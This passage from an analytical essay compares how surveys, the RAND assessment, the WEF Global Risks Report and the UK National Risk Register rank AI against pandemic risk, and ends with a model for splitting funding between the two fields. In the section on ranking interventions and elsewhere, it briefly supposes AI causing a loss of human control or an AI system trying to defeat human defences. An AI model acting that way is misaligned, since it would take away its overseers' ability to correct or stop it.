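The conclusion about catastrophic risk does not follow. For disasters that kill more than a billion people, Noy and Uher report the Oxford survey's estimates for engineered pandemics (10%) and natural pandemics (5%) but not its estimate for AI, which was also 5%. By these estimates, an AI disaster was half as likely as an engineered pandemic and as likely as a natural one. The survey is weak evidence for either order, but it shows that changing the threshold can reverse a ranking based on real forecasts as well as one based on invented figures.

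A ranking by benefit per dollar might differ again. Noy and Uher found no estimates of the costs and benefits of reducing AI risk. For volcanoes, they cite an estimate that a global monitoring system would cost $370 million a year and return at least ten times that in benefits. A funder who required a published cost-benefit estimate could therefore choose volcano monitoring over AI safety, although Ord puts the existential risk from volcanoes at only 0.01% over the next century.

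#### RAND's refusal to rank

The US government's assessment does not give an overall ranking. To comply with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to assess AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers the same four topics for each: how the disaster could happen, what its effects would be, how good the evidence is, and what could reduce the risk.

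They give probabilities where they can. Asteroids large enough to cause global devastation hit Earth about once in 10 million years, and a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. They found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to above 80%. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". For pandemics, they found strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens.

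Willis and colleagues thought that probabilities for such different risks would hide more information than they revealed. A single column of percentages would make a guess about AI look as reliable as a figure based on counts of past volcanic eruptions.

Besides deaths, they consider damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. A permanent loss of control over AI would seriously reduce human capabilities even if nobody died.

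The drawback of a side-by-side table is that officials with a limited budget must still weigh the criteria themselves to decide what to fund. But RAND's table points to different kinds of work for the two risks. For pandemics, it lists measures at every stage, from prevention to recovery. For AI, it lists ways to prevent or interrupt a catastrophe, but marks response and recovery as not applicable because the possible paths and outcomes are too uncertain.

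#### A survey of perceptions

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by the opinions of more than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments, international organisations and civil society. In August and September 2025, they rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 for the next two years and for the next ten.

Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tools such as sanctions, trade restrictions and supply chains against rival countries, ranked first over a two-year horizon. It ranked 19th over a ten-year horizon, where extreme weather ranked first.

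Respondents ranked AI 30th over a two-year horizon and 5th over a ten-year horizon, the largest change of any risk. Over two years, AI ranked below both infectious diseases and "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards", which came 28th. Over ten years, it ranked well above both, and the weapons category came 20th. Among forecasts and surveys of these risks, this is the clearest case in which a longer horizon alone puts AI ahead of biology.

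The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw harm from AI as fairly distant, or counted it under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If they counted it under other risks, AI's low short-term rank would partly reflect the difficulty of classifying a disaster with several causes. Engineered pandemics are even harder to find in the list, because they could count as infectious diseases or as biological weapons, and the weapons category also includes nuclear weapons.

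The World Economic Forum's survey defines a global risk as a possible event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. An inflation crisis can meet that definition without killing anyone, so the survey covers more than global catastrophes in the sense used by existential risk researchers.

A seven-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish a disaster that kills millions from one that kills everyone. Willis and colleagues discuss work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people's reactions grow more slowly than the size of a harm, and that people may underestimate events with enormous death tolls. A survey of perceived severity will therefore probably understate the difference between a large disaster and extinction.

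#### Britain's risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a more detailed security assessment and contains 95 risks and scenarios. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%. The scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms.

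Failure of the water supply is in the same square of the grid as a pandemic. Officials score harm to Britain and its interests on seven measures, including essential services, the economy and security, and the most severe consequences determine the overall score. They do not mean that losing drinking water in Britain would be as bad for humanity as a pandemic.

AI does not appear on the grid. The guide separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause harm over years. AI is in the chronic group, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 such risks.

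In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science and technology department has a separate AI risk register that covers such scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because AI is absent from the main grid, nobody can use the public register to compare loss of control with a pandemic, but its absence doesn't show that officials consider loss of control impossible. A fast loss of control would fit the definition of an acute risk better than that of a chronic one.

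### Why official lists look different

Risk lists made for governments and businesses help them prepare for disruption in the next few years. An emergency planner needs to know how many hospital beds or generators a scenario would require, so the British government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Existential risk researchers begin with those extremes. A pandemic might typically kill a million people but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. A planner would leave out the second possibility, even though it accounts for about 8 million expected deaths.

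An organisation's national remit also affects its ranking. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ranks respiratory infections with pandemic potential as the greatest risk to British health security over the next five years. Its job is to protect people from infections whatever their origin, so it has no reason to exclude natural pandemics. A researcher studying human extinction could reasonably exclude them, since most of the extinction risk from disease seems to come from engineered pathogens.

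Rankings also depend on who is surveyed. Businesses supplied 38% of the World Economic Forum's respondents, and companies have more immediate reasons to worry about tariffs than about human survival. Noy and Uher used estimates from specialists attending a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford.

Given the size of these differences, RAND's assessment is unusual. RAND wrote it for a government but considered extinction, because Congress had told officials to assess existential risks over the next 30 years. A list's purpose and the instructions behind it therefore seem to matter more than whether its readers work in government.

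### The case against ranking hazards one by one

Some researchers reject ranking itself. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), which appears in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas argue that the field pays too much attention to hazards, the events that set off a disaster. The harm also depends on exposure (who and what is in the way) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). Lists of catastrophes leave out many of the weaknesses that could help bring down a civilisation because those weaknesses seem too dull.

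Solar storms, for example, can do more harm now than in 1859 because people have come to depend on electricity. The 1859 storm, the largest that people have directly observed, mainly disrupted the telegraph. In 1989, a storm about a third as powerful cut off electricity for some 6 million people in Quebec for nine hours. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that a repeat of the 1859 storm could leave 130 million Americans without power for months or longer, though other studies expect only short outages.

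A ranking of hazards can also leave out the effects of disasters interacting. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of happening in a given decade and a major war has a 5% chance. Each has a 5% chance of causing civilisation to collapse if it happens alone. Ranked separately, the pandemic contributes a 0.1% risk of collapse and the war 0.25%, so war ranks first.

Suppose that a pandemic raises the chance of war from 5% to 25%, and that the two together have a 50% chance of causing collapse. The risk of a collapse that follows a pandemic is then about 0.33%, more than three times the original figure and higher than the risk from war without a pandemic. Preventing the pandemic is therefore more important than it appeared when the two risks were ranked separately.

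Researchers use "systemic risk" when one failure can spread through connected systems, and "polycrisis" for crises that do more harm together than they would separately. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), concentrates on the drivers of catastrophe and opens with a chapter called "Human choices drive risk". Willis and colleagues list AI's ability to worsen nuclear, biological and climate risks among its most significant consequences.

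#### Values and methods

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small and unrepresentative group has built its own moral and political ideas into the study of existential risk. They say the dominant approach combines a belief in humanity's technological transformation with an ethics that aims to maximise total welfare, including that of enormous numbers of future people. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might end from that view of why it matters, and to give more people a say in decisions that affect everyone.

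Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods, including its lists of separate hazards and its speculative probabilities. They were insiders who had worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that did much to establish the field.

Their point about values applies to the rules above. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, which gives weight to futures that many people may not want. Someone who thinks societies have stronger duties to people alive today, especially vulnerable ones, could reasonably prioritize more probable disasters. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote, warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one".

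But rejecting an ethics that counts future generations doesn't necessarily put biology ahead of AI. In the worked example, AI has more expected deaths than all pandemics, even though the calculation excludes people born in the future. Changing values may affect the ranking more by lowering the death threshold, and at a threshold of 10 million deaths, pandemics rank ahead of AI.

#### Why people still have to choose

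The objection has a practical weakness, because a list of vulnerabilities has to be ranked just as a list of hazards does. A funder with $10 million cannot repair them all, and a researcher can work on only a few problems. Money spent on stronger power grids is not available for vaccines or AI safety.

A better response is to rank interventions, such as respirators, tests of AI models and backup power, by how much they would reduce the total risk, including risks that arise from several disasters at once. The British government already does something similar by using national stockpiles and expert response teams to prepare for consequences that many disasters share.

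This approach may favour biology, because stockpiles, reliable utilities and trusted institutions would help in most pandemics but would help less against an AI system that was trying to defeat human defences. Reducing society's dependence on systems that nobody can switch off could help with AI, but its cost is harder to estimate than that of a stockpile. The availability of general measures against one risk is therefore not evidence that the other is less important.

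### Spending on both risks

A large funder can divide its money between the two fields, moving it towards whichever offers more benefit from the next dollar until that benefit is the same in both.

If each doubling of spending in a field does the same amount of good, the best split is simple to calculate. Let *a* be the harm expected from AI multiplied by the tractability of work on it, and let *b* be the same product for pandemics. For a total budget *B*, with *x* spent on AI, the good done is proportional to:

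*a* ln(*x*) + *b* ln(*B* − *x*)

This is highest when *x*/*B* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so each field should receive a share of the money equal to its share of the combined harm and tractability. The next table applies this rule to the worked example.

| Harm counted | Tractability | AI's share | Biology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, engineered pandemics only | Equal | 82% | 18% |
| Expected deaths, engineered pandemics only | Biology five times as tractable | 48% | 52% |
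| Expected deaths, pandemics of every origin | Equal | 64% | 36% |
| Extinction only | Equal | 91% | 9% |

Biology receives a substantial share of the money in most of these cases, even when AI ranks first. In the second case, biology ranks first by a small margin, and the best policy is to divide it almost equally. A ranking that showed only first and second place would make this look like a complete reversal.

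These are shares of total world spending, not of each donor's giving. AI receives $500 million and biology $1 billion, so AI has a third of the total, which is less than its best share in every row. A small donor who accepted these figures would therefore give everything to AI, and so would later donors until AI reached its best share. If biology were more than nine times as tractable, they would give everything to biology instead.

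The comparison with a financial portfolio is limited because investors and donors have different reasons to diversify. Investors hold many assets partly to reduce the chance of a large loss, even if that lowers their average return. Donors who want to save as many lives as possible have reason to split their money because the best opportunities in each field run out. Uncertainty alone doesn't give them a reason to split it.

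Donors who distrust their own estimates may still want to keep some money in both fields. Small programmes can show how tractable a problem is, and they keep trained people available in case the estimates change. An amount can be too small to be useful, though. A 9% share of $1.5 billion would support many biosecurity projects, but 9% of $100,000 might not pay for one researcher.

Some measures, such as screening DNA orders, belong in both the AI and the synthetic biology parts of the portfolio. A funder who judged them only by their contribution to one field would undervalue them.
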